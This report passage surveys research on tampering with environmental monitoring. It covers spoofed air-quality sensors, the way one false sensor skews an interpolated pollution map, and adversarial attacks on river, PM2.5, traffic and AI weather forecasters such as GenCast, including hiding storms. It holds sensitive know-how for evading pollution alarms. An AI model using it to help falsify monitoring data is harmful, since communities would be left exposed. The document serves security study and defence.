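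Guidance specific to these networks is scarce and voluntary. OPENAIR's *Cybersecurity for air quality monitoring networks* (2023), a factsheet for Australian local governments, warns of tampering with sensor data. Its checklist covers identity management, user authentication, data in transit and the physical security of devices, but not replayed messages. Items such as "Ensure communication security" leave the buyer to decide what is good enough.

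In 2018, Luo and colleagues recommended mutual authentication and a different private key in the protected memory of every sensor, so that an attacker who extracts one key cannot impersonate the other sensors. They also recommended secure boot, which prevents a device from starting if someone has changed its software.

Security hardware is no longer expensive to add to new devices. Fu puts the price of a processor with secure boot and encryption at about two dollars, and that of a separate security chip at about 50 cents. In tests, creating or checking a signature took under half a second, which is negligible for a device that reports every two minutes. Fu blames poor design and ignorance more than hardware for weak security. Sensors already installed are harder to secure, since the processor in the PurpleAir units that Gao and colleagues examined had no built-in security features and a software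 update cannot add them.

Members of the same research group have built an alternative. Luo's 2022 dissertation, *Towards Secure and Trustworthy IoT Systems*, presents an air monitor whose processor isolates sensitive code from the rest of the software. The dissertation also demonstrates five kinds of attack that can still succeed on such processors, so careful programming is still necessary. In *A Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Air Quality Monitoring System with Low-cost Sensors*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe a network they were setting up in Orlando with this technology.

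### How one false sensor changes a map

Maps have to estimate pollution in the gaps between sensors. A common method is inverse-square distance weighting, which gives each reading a weight of 1/d², where d is the distance from the sensor to the point in question:

estimate = Σ(reading / d²) / Σ(1 / d²)

Suppose three honest sensors, each 1 km from a school, read 40 µg/m³, and a false one 0.25 km away reads 10. Each honest sensor has a weight of 1. The false one has a weight of 1/0.25², or 16. The estimate for the school is

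(3 × 40 + 16 × 10) / (3 + 16) = 280 / 19 ≈ 14.7 µg/m³

The falsified sensor is one of four but has 84% of the weight, so the estimate is 14.7 µg/m³ when the true concentration is 40. The US index classes 40 µg/m³ as "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups", a category that starts at 35.5, but 14.7 as only "Moderate", so the system misses the pollution. Bringing the estimate back to 35.5 would take 91 accurate sensors at 1 km instead of three.

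The same arrangement can produce a false alarm. If the unaltered sensors read 10 µg/m³ and the falsified one reads 100 µg/m³, the estimate is about 86 µg/m³, which is "Unhealthy".

A false location can be as useful to an attacker as a false reading because the estimate depends so heavily on distance. If the false sensor in the first example were 2 km from the school, its weight would be only 0.25 and the estimate would be 37.7, still in the correct category. Owners choose where their sensors appear on the map, and many have innocent reasons to be inexact. *GGIS study examines how location privacy concerns shape crowdsourced socio-environmental data* (Keister, 2026) describes research by the geographer Yue Lin on PurpleAir owners who move their map pins to protect their privacy. Moving a pin from 0.25 km to 0.5 km from the school would cut the sensor's weight from 16 to 4, but a rule that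 rejected every doubtful location would also exclude honest volunteers.

An attacker might also add many sensors at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *The Internet of Things* (2016) lists Sybil attacks and fake locations among the threats that authentication in sensor networks has to address. A map that used the median reading would ignore one false sensor among three honest ones, but if four false sensors agreed with each other, the map would show their reading.

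### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that a message came from a device with a particular key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reading was correct when the device signed it. When Morand and colleagues heated a gas cell with a laser, the voltage was wrong before it reached the processor. A secure monitor would have signed and encrypted the false concentration, and the server would have accepted it.

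Someone who opens the case can also interfere with the wire between the sensing component and the processor. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (Lorenz, Thamsen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to detect a replaced component. The method applies an alternating current to the sensor and compares its electrical response with one recorded before installation. It was tested on commercial temperature sensors with laboratory equipment. For one model, it never accepted a sensor of a different type, but it accepted another unit of the same model 29.9% of the time. For a second model, it accepted another unit of the same model 1.7% of the time. No one appears to have tried the method on pollution sensors, and it would not help if the original component were sampling unrepresentative air.

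A factory manager could easily feed filtered air to the factory's own monitor without breaking any encryption, because the device would still have the right key and intact software. Location checks would catch an owner who moved a monitor to another town, but not one who moved it to the other side of the garden. Covert manipulation in water treatment poses a similar problem when the attacker already controls equipment that the operator trusts.

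Authentication still makes this kind of fraud more expensive and easier to trace. In the network that Luo and colleagues studied, an attacker could impersonate ten sensors with one program. If every device had its own protected key, the attacker would have to buy ten real sensors, which would cost about $2,500 for PurpleAir units. Once an investigator found one of them, the operator could block its key and remove all its readings. Authentication also helps methods that estimate the true pollution level from a mixture of compromised and uncompromised sensors, since these methods generally fail if the attacker controls too many sensors.

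## Small input changes that mislead air and water quality forecasts

A forecasting model combines many measurements, so someone who alters some of them may be able to change the forecast without making any single value look strange. Direct tests on PM2.5 or ozone forecasters are hard to find. The closest air-related studies, such as *Forecasting Fails*, test attacks on weather models. The main experiment in pollution monitoring involves rivers. Researchers have answered some of the questions it leaves open in work on general-purpose forecasting models, a simulated clean room, household electricity and road traffic.

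### An attack on a model of 482 river basins

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction*, tested a neural network that predicts 20 properties of river water in 482 US basins. The properties include temperature, dissolved oxygen, and nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus. The network is a long short-term memory model (LSTM), which processes a series step by step and carries information forward in an internal memory. It uses a full year of daily data for each prediction. The records ran from 1982 to 2018, and the team held out every fifth year for testing.

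The accuracy score was the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which is common in river modelling:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between predictions and measurements, β is the average prediction divided by the average measurement, and γ is the same ratio for the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values vary. A perfect model scores 1, and a score below −0.41 is worse than always predicting the average. Before any attack, the median score across the basins was 0.94 for temperature and 0.80 for dissolved oxygen, but only 0.46 for total phosphorus and less than 0.4 for ammonia and ammonium combined.

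Xia and colleagues then used PGD to change the model's inputs. They altered 10% or 20% of the data, with a budget of 0.05 or 0.1 and steps of a quarter of the budget, and averaged the results over these settings. The inputs were scaled so that 0 was the lowest value in the training data and 1 the highest, so a budget of 0.1 presumably allows a change of a tenth of that range. Most inputs used a logarithmic scale, on which a tenth of the range can be a large change. If runoff in the training data ranged from 0.01 to 100 millimetres a day, the attacker could multiply or divide a day's value by about 2.5.

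The attack reduced the median score by 27.1% for suspended sediment, 22.1% for dissolved carbon dioxide, and 16.5% for ammonia and ammonium. The reduction was 5.1% to 9.7% for minerals that dissolve out of rock, such as magnesium and potassium, and only 2.3% for temperature and dissolved oxygen.

Scores tended to fall by the largest percentage for the properties that the model already predicted badly. This is partly because the same drop is a larger percentage of a low score. The score for temperature fell by roughly 0.02 from 0.94, while the scores for ammonia and ammonium fell by at most about 0.07 from below 0.4. The percentage drops differ by a factor of seven, but the point drops differ by a factor of about three at most.

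### Deliberate changes compared with accidents

The study also simulated faulty data by moving 10% of the input values to the top or bottom of their range. The score for ammonia and ammonium fell by 21.7%, compared with 16.5% under PGD. The score for carbon dioxide fell by 19.2%, slightly less than under PGD. On these figures, an attacker might gain little by optimising the changes.

The two tests are not equivalent, however. An outlier could move a value across its whole range, whereas PGD could move it by a tenth at most. The team also put the outliers into the training data, but it is unclear from the paper whether PGD altered training data or test data. A third test used random noise to change 30% or 40% of the data by 40% or 50%, again much more than PGD's limit. None of the tests compared deliberate and random changes of the same size, so the results can't show how much the optimisation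 adds.

Corrupting the measured water quality values, which the model learns to reproduce, did far more damage than either kind of input change. With outliers in these values, more than half of the basins lost over 50% of their score for 18 of the 20 properties, all but temperature and dissolved oxygen. Corrupting these values is closer to a poisoning attack than to an evasion attack, and the damage suggests that an agency should protect its historical water samples at least as carefully as the data its model reads every day. Extreme values are easier to find and remove than small perturbations.

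### What the river study cannot show

The model's inputs were mainly weather, runoff and satellite data on vegetation, along with rainfall chemistry and fixed facts about each basin. They did not include readings from pollution sensors in the river. To carry out this attack, a factory that discharged ammonia would therefore have to change a national weather dataset or the official record of the river's flow, rather than tamper with the monitor beside its outlet. A flow gauge is the more plausible target, since it is at a single site and runoff was the most important input for most properties in the study. But the team did not test an attack on runoff alone.

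The study did not test an alarm either, and KGE is a poor substitute for that test. If every prediction is 20% too low, the correlation is still 1 but β and γ are both 0.8, which gives a score of 0.72. Predictions that are all 20% too high get the same score, with β and γ both 1.2, even though the first error could cause missed detections and the second could cause false alarms.

Even without an attacker, this model might not reliably warn of high nutrient levels. On the Maumee River in Ohio, it scored fairly well for total phosphorus (0.63), but its daily predictions differed considerably from daily measurements that the team had kept out of training and testing. Nutrient levels often jump after a storm or when farmers spread fertiliser. Weekly or monthly samples miss many of these jumps, so a model trained on such samples may fail to predict later ones.

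Not all LSTMs are easy to mislead. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) found that an LSTM for wind farms was quite robust to attacks with a budget of 0.15 that simply tried to make the forecast wrong. Attacks that aimed for a particular false forecast did not closely match it until the budget reached 3.0, 20 times as large. The two studies may scale their inputs differently, so their budgets do not show which model is more robust.

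### General-purpose forecasting models

Unlike the river model, which learned from one kind of data, a time-series foundation model trains on a huge collection of unrelated series, such as sales, electricity use and traffic, and can then forecast a new series without further training. Developers publish many of these models in full, so an attacker who knows which one an agency uses may have white-box knowledge of it.

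Zhang and colleagues attacked six such models on eight datasets, none of which contained air quality data. They limited both the number and the size of the changes:

‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

δ is the list of changes, and L is the number of readings the model receives, which is 128 in the main tests. The first condition lets the attacker change at most a fraction r of the readings, and the second is the usual perturbation budget. With r = 0.25, the attacker can change 32 readings, which would be the last 32 hours of an hourly series. The main results are averages over r and ε values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so they include attacks that changed every reading.

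The size of these changes is unclear. The paper multiplies ε by the variance of the series, which is the square of the standard deviation. If a PM2.5 series has a standard deviation of 10 µg/m³, its variance is 100, so taken literally, even the smallest ε, 0.25, would allow a change of 25 µg/m³. If the researchers scaled the data first or meant the standard deviation, the limit would be only 2.5 µg/m³. An operator would be much more likely to notice the larger change.

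TimesFM, a model from Google, was one of the most accurate forecasters on clean data and by far the easiest to mislead. PGD raised its error to between 16 and 50 times the original, depending on the dataset. It raised the error of the other three models it could attack by 4% to 163%. PGD could not attack the remaining two because they convert readings into a fixed set of categories, which makes the gradient it needs unusable.

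Of the eight datasets, the one on weather was the closest to air quality. On it, the PGD attack raised TimesFM's error 39-fold and UniTS's by 40%, although the two models were equally accurate before the attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that their measure can exaggerate the damage when the original error is very small, but that can't explain such a large gap between two models that started with the same error. They suggest that UniTS benefits from having learned several tasks at once.

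An attacker who could only query the models did less damage to TimesFM. One query-only attack still raised its error to between two and five times the original, but never raised the error of UniTS by more than 23%.

### Steering a forecast towards a chosen result

A polluter would usually want a particular wrong forecast. Zhang and colleagues defined the attacker's target as

target = a × forecast + c(τ)

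where τ is the number of steps ahead. Setting a to 0.5 halves the forecast, 2 doubles it and −1 flips it. The term c(τ) can add a drift that grows with each step. The table shows how much of the gap between the original forecast and the target the attack closed, averaged over datasets and budgets. A value of 1 means that the forecast matched the target exactly, and a negative value means that it moved further away.

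| Intended result | TimesFM, PGD | TimesFM, queries only | Moirai, PGD | UniTS, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 | −0.76 |
| Double | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Flip | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Drift (0.05 per step) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.17 |

If these averages applied to PM2.5, an attacker who tried to halve a TimesFM forecast of 45 µg/m³ would lower it to about 29, and an alarm set at 35 would not sound. The same attack would lower a forecast of 60 only to 39, so the alarm would still sound. An attacker who tried to double a forecast of 25 would raise it to about 40 and cause a false alarm. A flip is less useful here because it would turn a concentration of 40 into −40, which any basic check would reject.

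Changing only part of a forecast was much harder. When the target differed from the original in only a quarter or half of the steps, PGD still worked partly on TimesFM and slightly on Moirai, but it moved the other two models' forecasts further from the target. This is partly due to the measure, because such a target is already close to the original forecast and any unwanted change elsewhere counts heavily. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker could make a whole day look cleaner more easily than they could add a false smog peak at 8 a.m.

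Attacks also did more damage when the models received more data. With 512 readings instead of 128, and PGD able to alter half of them, the forecasting error grew more than sevenfold. In targeted attacks, allowing the attacker to change more did not always help, because beyond a certain point the forecast overshot the target.

### Whether these models forecast PM2.5

In *Beyond traditional models*, Rollo, Angelinelli and colleagues (2026) compared two foundation models, TimesFM and IBM's Granite, with three conventional neural networks on 34 time series from low-cost PM2.5 sensors in ten cities, including Delhi, Lima and Southampton. The foundation models gave consistently better forecasts, especially over short periods, and were competitive even without training on local data.

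This test used past data, so it gives agencies a reason to adopt these models but does not show that any agency has done so. A free model that needs no training is attractive for a city whose new sensor network has collected little data.

The 50-fold increase in error does not apply directly to PM2.5 forecasting, because it was measured on the version of TimesFM with 200 million parameters, while Rollo and colleagues used one with 500 million. Zhang and colleagues found the larger version less vulnerable, but suspected that this was only because its forecasts in their tests were less accurate before any attack. The PM2.5 version also received weather data, which could make it harder to mislead through the particle readings alone or could give an attacker another input to alter.

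Data cleaning would stop some attacks. Before forecasting, Rollo and colleagues removed sensor readings far outside the usual range and filled the gaps with a straight line between the neighbouring values. This would probably remove a large false peak, but it would not remove a change of 2 µg/m³. It could also remove a real short peak, as could the proposed filter for heat attacks.

They also found that the length of the input window had little effect on accuracy. Since longer inputs made the attacks by Zhang and colleagues more damaging, an operator might be able to limit the damage by using a shorter window, while losing little accuracy. Someone would have to test this on PM2.5 data before relying on it.

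### Attacking a detector without a copy of it

PGD needs the model's gradient, which an attacker may not have. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, tested how far such an attacker can rely on transferability. One of their two datasets came from sensors that imitated a clean room, the kind of space where factories make computer chips, and included readings for air quality, gas, temperature, humidity and light. The anomaly detectors had to recognise events such as degraded air or excessive humidity.

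The attacker in this study had the training and test data but did not know the detector's design. The team trained its own small neural network on the same data, built perturbations against it and used them on six other models. They changed only continuous values, not switches or other on-off settings, and kept the changed values within valid ranges. The table shows the share of anomalies that each of five of the six models detected under PGD.

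| Detector | No attack | ε = 0.11 | ε = 0.21 | ε = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.896 | 0.754 |
| XGBoost | 0.970 | 0.881 | 0.851 | 0.679 |
| Random forest | 0.955 | 0.903 | 0.866 | 0.664 |
| Smaller neural network | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.560 | 0.493 |
| Deeper neural network | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.470 |

The first three models combine many decision trees, each of which reaches a result by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. They detected anomalies best on clean data, but the attack weakened them even though it was generated using a different type of model. CatBoost missed 2.2% of anomalies without an attack and 10.4% at ε = 0.21. The deeper neural network's performance barely changed, but it missed more than half of the anomalies with or without the attack, so its stability has little practical value.

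The rates in the table are all consistent with a test set of only 134 anomalies. If that was its size, CatBoost's decline from 0.978 to 0.940 amounts to five more missed events. The results also don't separate air quality from temperature or humidity, so the attack may have hidden mostly anomalies unrelated to pollution. On the second dataset, which covers electric vehicle charging, CatBoost's detection rate fell more steeply, from 0.921 to 0.754 at ε = 0.21.

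Meskini and colleagues also tried to detect manipulated inputs. They trained a second CatBoost model to distinguish clean data from slightly manipulated data. On the clean-room data it reached an F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of warnings that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The model did equally well on types of attack that were missing from its training data. A neural network given the same task scored between 0.62 and 0.66, and a method that looked for unusual inputs without being trained on any attacks scored about 0.4. Rounding or smoothing the readings to expose an attack worked well for a few models and poorly for most.

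The score of 0.99 would probably be lower in real use. All four attacks relied on gradients, and none tried to evade the second model. An attacker who knew about the second model could optimise for input changes that fool both models.

### Choosing when to attack

A monitoring system receives data continuously, so an attacker has to decide at each moment whether to interfere, without knowing what data will come next. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with household electricity data. The attacker in this study knows the forecasting model but sees only recent measurements, and changes fewer than 10% of the time steps.

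To choose those steps, the method calculates a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a given probability. It attacks when the interval is wider than nearly all recent ones. Many of the attacks therefore happened during peaks in electricity use. On data from one household, the error in the attacked steps was up to 2.17 times as large as under an attack that did not select its steps. On data from 25 houses in Texas, it was up to 2.42 times as large.

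These figures compare two attacks. They don't show how much either attack worsened the forecast, because the paper doesn't report the error for the same moments on clean data. Peaks are hard to forecast even without an attack, so some of the difference may come from the choice of moments rather than the manipulation. The advantage also shrank as the budget grew. With one method on the single household, it fell from 2.17 times at ε = 0.05 to 1.08 times at ε = 0.15.

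Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the selected steps as those at which the model is most confident, but these steps have wide intervals, which normally mean that a model is unsure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that attacks are effective when the model is unsure.

Selective attacks were also harder to detect. For the simplest method at ε = 0.05, an attack detector's F1 score on the single household fell from 0.369 to 0.165. But the detector was already poor, and a high F1 score is harder to achieve when fewer of the readings are attacked.

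An attacker who wanted to influence a pollution alarm would probably wait for a forecast close to the limit, as in the earlier example of the 24-reading forecaster, rather than for a wide interval. Pollution peaks would still offer many opportunities, because forecasts approach the limit then and rapid changes make a false reading harder to notice.

### Altering a few stations in a network

Some forecasting models process a whole monitoring network at once by representing it as a graph linking stations that are close together or behave alike. Each station's forecast uses data from the stations linked to it, so a false reading at one station can alter the forecast for places where every instrument works correctly. Rollo and colleagues list several graph-based PM2.5 forecasting models published between 2023 and 2026.

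The clearest demonstration comes from older work on road traffic. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) attacked forecasts for 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Altering 10% of the sensors roughly tripled the average error across the whole network, from 1.975 to 6.133. In Los Angeles, where the model was already much less accurate, attacks on the same share of sensors raised the error by at most 25%, from 6.35 to 7.94.

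The changes to the chosen sensors were large, with a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or half the full range. For an air quality network whose readings span 0 to 200 µg/m³, that would be a change of up to 100 µg/m³. The attack is subtle only in that 90% of the stations report correct values.

Liu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the squared change that an attack can cause inside the forecasting network:

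(λβC)²ᴸ · ε² · η

Here η is the number of altered sensors, C is the largest number of neighbours that any sensor has, L is the number of layers in the network, and λ and β are constants that depend on the model. Doubling η doubles the limit, and doubling the budget quadruples it. Doubling C has the largest effect, raising the limit 16-fold in a two-layer network. The limit describes the worst case rather than typical damage, but it indicates why a densely connected graph could spread a false reading further.

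The attack also transferred to a model that the attacker could not inspect. With full access to the model and the true future values, the attack raised the Bay Area error from 2.03 to 6.47. When the team built the attack on a substitute model, the error rose from 1.98 to 4.56, an increase almost 60% as large.

The attacker's choice of sensors made little difference. Controlling the most influential ones produced an error of 6.13, compared with 5.90 for a random selection. A tenth of a 76-sensor network like Philadelphia's would be seven or eight devices. If air quality models behave similarly, an attacker could use the sensors easiest to reach.

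## Misleading pollution forecasts through weather data

A pollution forecast depends on the weather as well as on emissions, so an attacker could distort it by altering weather data, without changing any pollution reading. Wind carries pollution away, rain washes particles out of the air, and sunlight and heat speed up the reactions that form ozone. Temperature also affects how high pollution can rise. On a still winter night, a layer of warm air can sit above the cold air near the ground and trap a city's exhaust.

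A simple textbook model treats a city as a box with air blowing through it:

C = qL / (uH)

The model estimates the pollution concentration that a city adds to the air as C = qL/(uH), where q is the city's emissions per square metre per second, L is its length along the wind, u is the wind speed and H is the height to which pollution mixes. Suppose a city 20 km long emits 2 µg of particles per square metre each second, the wind blows at 2 metres per second and pollution mixes up to 500 metres. The model gives 40 µg/m³, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 35 µg/m³. If someone raises the wind forecast to 3 metres per second, the model gives about 27 µg/m³ and the alarm does not go off.

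No one appears to have published an attack on an AI model of atmospheric chemistry. The evidence comes from attacks on weather models, some of which supply pollution models with data or resemble them in design.

### How pollution models use weather data

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AirMPA*, present a global model that forecasts pollution separately from the weather. It covers 13 pollutant measures up to five days ahead, in 12-hour steps, on a grid with a spacing of 0.4 degrees. Each step has the form

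P̂ₜ = f(Pₜ₋₂, Pₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ₋₁, Eₜ, τₜ)

P stands for maps of pollutants, M for maps of weather, E for estimated emissions and τ for the time of the forecast. Mₜ is the weather at the future time being predicted, so it has to come from a separate weather forecast. Wang and colleagues used forecasts from FuXi-2.0, an AI model, and from a physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Someone who corrupted those forecasts would corrupt AirMPA's input without access to AirMPA itself. AirMPA also reuses its own pollutant maps as inputs for later steps, so an early error can carry forward.

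*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) introduced Microsoft's Aurora, which predicts weather and pollution together. Its developers trained it on a large collection of weather and climate data and then adapted it to air pollution. According to *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026), the air-pollution version receives two complete states of the atmosphere 12 hours apart and predicts the next one. It produces a five-day global forecast in under a minute.

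Both models start from pollutant maps from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), which ECMWF operates. AirMPA had lower errors than CAMS's physics-based forecasts in about 90% of comparisons, so forecasters have good reason to want such models.

### How observations become a starting state

Stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere at scattered places and times, but a model needs a value at every grid point. Data assimilation fills the grid. It starts from an earlier short-range forecast, called the background, and adjusts it to fit the new observations, giving more weight to whichever source has the smaller expected error. For a single value x, this means minimising

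(x − b)² / σb² + (x − y)² / σo²

where b is the background, y the observation, and σb and σo their expected errors. If the background is 20 °C with an expected error of 1 °C, and a satellite reports 23 °C with an expected error of 2 °C, the result is 20.6 °C. An attacker who had raised the satellite's reading from 20 to 23 would therefore have moved the starting state by only 0.6 degrees. Real systems solve this problem for millions of linked values at once. CAMS combines satellite and ground measurements of pollutants in a similar way.

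Assimilation weakens the effect of a false observation, but it also helps an attacker hide one. Forecasters expect errors in the starting state, and a change smaller than those errors is hard to distinguish from them.

### The attack on GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that they considered the leading AI weather forecaster at the time. GenCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the previous two. As a diffusion model, it starts each prediction from random noise, which it gradually removes over 40 steps. Different starting noise leads to a different forecast, so forecasters run the model several times to get a range of outcomes.

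The attacker looks for changes δₜ and δₜ₋₁ to the two input states that

minimise A( f(Xₜ + δₜ, Xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁, j, n) )

subject to μᵥ = 0 and σᵥ ≤ ε for every variable v

X stands for the true states and f for an approximate forecast j steps ahead, computed with n denoising steps. A measures how far the forecast is from what the attacker wants. For example, to create a false forecast of a storm over London, the attacker sets A to the negative of the lowest forecast wind speed in a box around the city, so that minimising A raises the forecast wind speed throughout the box.

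The two conditions require the changes to each variable, such as temperature at a given height, to average zero over the whole grid and have a standard deviation of at most ε. Unlike the usual perturbation budget, they set no separate cap on the change at any one point.

The gradient takes a great deal of computation because there are 40 denoising steps, and the random starting noise means that a change that works in one run may fail in the next. Earlier attacks on diffusion models simplified the problem by using a single noise level, but an attacker can change the forecast a great deal at a high level and barely at all at a low one. Imgrund and colleagues instead divided the noise range into n parts, drew one level from each and removed the noise through those levels in order. They needed only two levels, and drew new ones for each of the attack's 50 optimisation steps. With a single level,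 the attack changed rainfall only 34% as much as it did with two, and wind speed 59% as much.

For the main test, the team picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the starting state two days before that time. A false forecast counted as extreme if it passed a threshold based on the top 1% of departures from the seasonal norm.

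| Variable | Average noise needed for a false extreme | Average change at the largest budget, 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The added wind alone is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Sites far from the equator needed somewhat more noise but stayed within the budget. The results are averages, so they don't show what share of individual attempts succeeded.

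Imgrund and colleagues also hid three real events by altering the data two and a half days before each peak. For Cyclone Amphan, which hit South Asia in 2020, the false forecast removed the rain from the target region and showed the storm weakening plausibly over the sea. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it moved the landfall away from New Orleans. For the European heat wave of 2006, it hid the heat but predicted 5–10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would surely question. The team suggests that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

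### What "under 0.1%" means

In the paper's experiments, the attacker could alter all of the more than five million values in a weather state, each by a tiny amount. The percentages in the experiments describe the size of these changes, but the abstract says the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, which suggests that nearly all of them stay the same.

The percentages are relative to the usual error of a short-range forecast. If that error is 1 °C, a limit of 0.25%, taken literally, allows a typical change of 0.0025 °C. If the limit instead applies to the increase in total error, it allows a change of about 0.07 °C, because the squares of independent errors add. A forecaster would be unlikely to notice either change.

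The team chose 0.25% to represent control of one satellite. About 100 satellites feed ECMWF's assimilation system, so the team estimated that an average satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error, then set a lower limit to be cautious. The limit is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement of what a hijacked satellite could do.

They also tested whether anyone could detect the altered states under theoretically ideal conditions. Detection succeeded in fewer than 3.1% of cases, which is about what a detector would achieve by flagging 3% of all weather data at random. They concluded that detection is unlikely to work in practice.

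### A false forecast for one city

Limiting the average and spread of the changes to weather data does not guarantee a realistic weather map. Neighbouring places usually have similar weather, and so do consecutive days. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) designed an attack to preserve these patterns while changing the forecast only at a chosen place.

FABLE uses a wavelet transform, which separates broad patterns from fine detail. For example, two neighbouring temperatures of 20 and 22 °C have an average of 21 and a difference of 2. If an attacker changes them to 19 and 23, the difference grows to 4 but the average stays the same. FABLE applies the transform across time, latitude and longitude, which gives eight components. It leaves the smoothest component unchanged and penalises changes to the finest details least.

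Deng and colleagues tested the attack on two weather models. CLCRN forecast daily temperature and precipitation at 1,320 places in North America, and the attacks targeted ten major US cities. FourCastNet forecast temperature and solar radiation on a coarse global grid. For temperature, the attacker tried to move the forecast by 9 to 10 degrees. The table shows how far, in standardised units, the altered forecast was from the attacker's goal at the target and elsewhere. Lower numbers are better for the attacker.

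| Attack | N. American temperature: target / elsewhere | N. American precipitation: target / elsewhere | Global temperature: target / elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.37 / 1.3 | 69.4 / 61 | 3.05 / 22 |
| ALA (adaptive steps) | 0.36 / 2.4 | 63.0 / 147 | 0.63 / 14 |
| PGD | 0.41 / 9.7 | 63.0 / 144 | 0.69 / 37 |
| Best of several random changes | 2.22 / 288 | 69.0 / 5,143 | 37.62 / 6,237 |

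FABLE worked best on North American temperature, where it matched the other methods at the target and had much less effect elsewhere. ALA did better on both measures for global temperature. For precipitation, FABLE came no closer to its target than random changes did, and PGD improved on random changes by only about 9%. Imgrund and colleagues found rain the easiest variable to falsify, but they tried to produce as much rain as possible, which is probably easier than producing a chosen amount.

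FABLE's altered data were closer to the originals than any other method's on all four datasets. For global temperature, the average change was about 0.2 °C, but the attack could change any single value by up to 2.5 standard deviations, or more than 50 °C, so the data could include large local changes even with a small average.

The team then ran three standard anomaly detectors on the global temperature data. For every 100 inputs that FABLE had altered, the most sensitive detector caught 95 but, judging by its precision score, also flagged about 51 clean ones. Another caught 53 and flagged about 30 clean ones, and the third caught only 7. Nearly all the data a weather centre receives are genuine, so almost every warning from the most sensitive detector would be wrong.

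FABLE alters only one variable at a time. In a full weather state, a false temperature would also have to fit the pressure, wind and humidity around it, and Deng and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Could an attacker do this to a real forecast?

Both attacks assume white-box knowledge of the model, on the grounds that developers publish most leading AI weather models. Anyone can also download the air-pollution version of Aurora.

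An attacker without the target model would have to build perturbations on another model, and these seem to transfer only to a limited extent. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) applied perturbations built for GenCast to GraphCast, another Google model. They reduced predicted rainfall by less than on GenCast and succeeded less often. The method, called AOWF in the study, appears to be the one by Imgrund and colleagues.

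The assumption that the attacker can edit the finished grid is harder to defend. Someone who controlled a satellite could change only its raw observations, which the assimilation system then combines with the background and data from every other source. The attacker would have to find false observations that still produced the desired pattern after this step, and neither study tested whether that is possible.

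Imgrund and colleagues argue that the assumption is still plausible. Satellites supply about 90% of the assimilated data, and a single satellite in polar orbit can influence every grid point because it scans the whole Earth in roughly 12 hours. An attacker might bribe or plant an insider, tamper with transmissions or break into a ground station, and a government could falsify data from its own satellite. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) cites a partial precedent for a break-in, a 2014 intrusion at the US weather agency NOAA that disrupted satellite data. However, interrupting data is much easier than replacing them with carefully calculated values.

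No weather service appears to have replied formally to the GenCast attack. The closest thing to a reply is *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper that the technology company Eviden produced under contract to ECMWF. Two ECMWF staff were among its reviewers, but it does not represent ECMWF's official position. Mahendran et al. accept that white-box access is realistic and that a state might manipulate its own satellites. But they stress that no one has seen such an attack on an operational system, and that it would take substantial expertise and sustained effort because weather centres secure and check their incoming data.

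Mahendran and colleagues also compare AI models with physics-based ones. An attacker could in principle mislead both, but an AI model's gradient makes a harmful change easy to find. The researchers consider the search infeasible for a physics-based model because it would take too much time and computation.

The two groups disagree most on what to do. Imgrund and colleagues want to delay large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data sources. Mahendran and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, better security and voluntary codes of conduct, but not a delay. The case against a delay is easier to defend while the attack on raw observations remains untested. That could change, because ECMWF is also exploring models that forecast directly from observations, without assimilation. With such a model, an attacker could compute the gradient back to the satellite's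 readings.

### What would have to be true for pollution forecasts

An attack through weather data would work only if the pollution model responded strongly enough to false weather. Wang and colleagues give a rough indication of how much weather errors affect one such model, AirMPA. When they replaced its weather forecasts from FuXi with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, the average pollution error fell by 1.2% one day ahead, 8.4% three days ahead and 16% five days ahead. Ordinary weather errors therefore have little effect on the next day's pollution forecast and much more on forecasts several days ahead. A deliberate error could be far larger than FuXi's usual ones, so an attack might still affect the next day's forecast.

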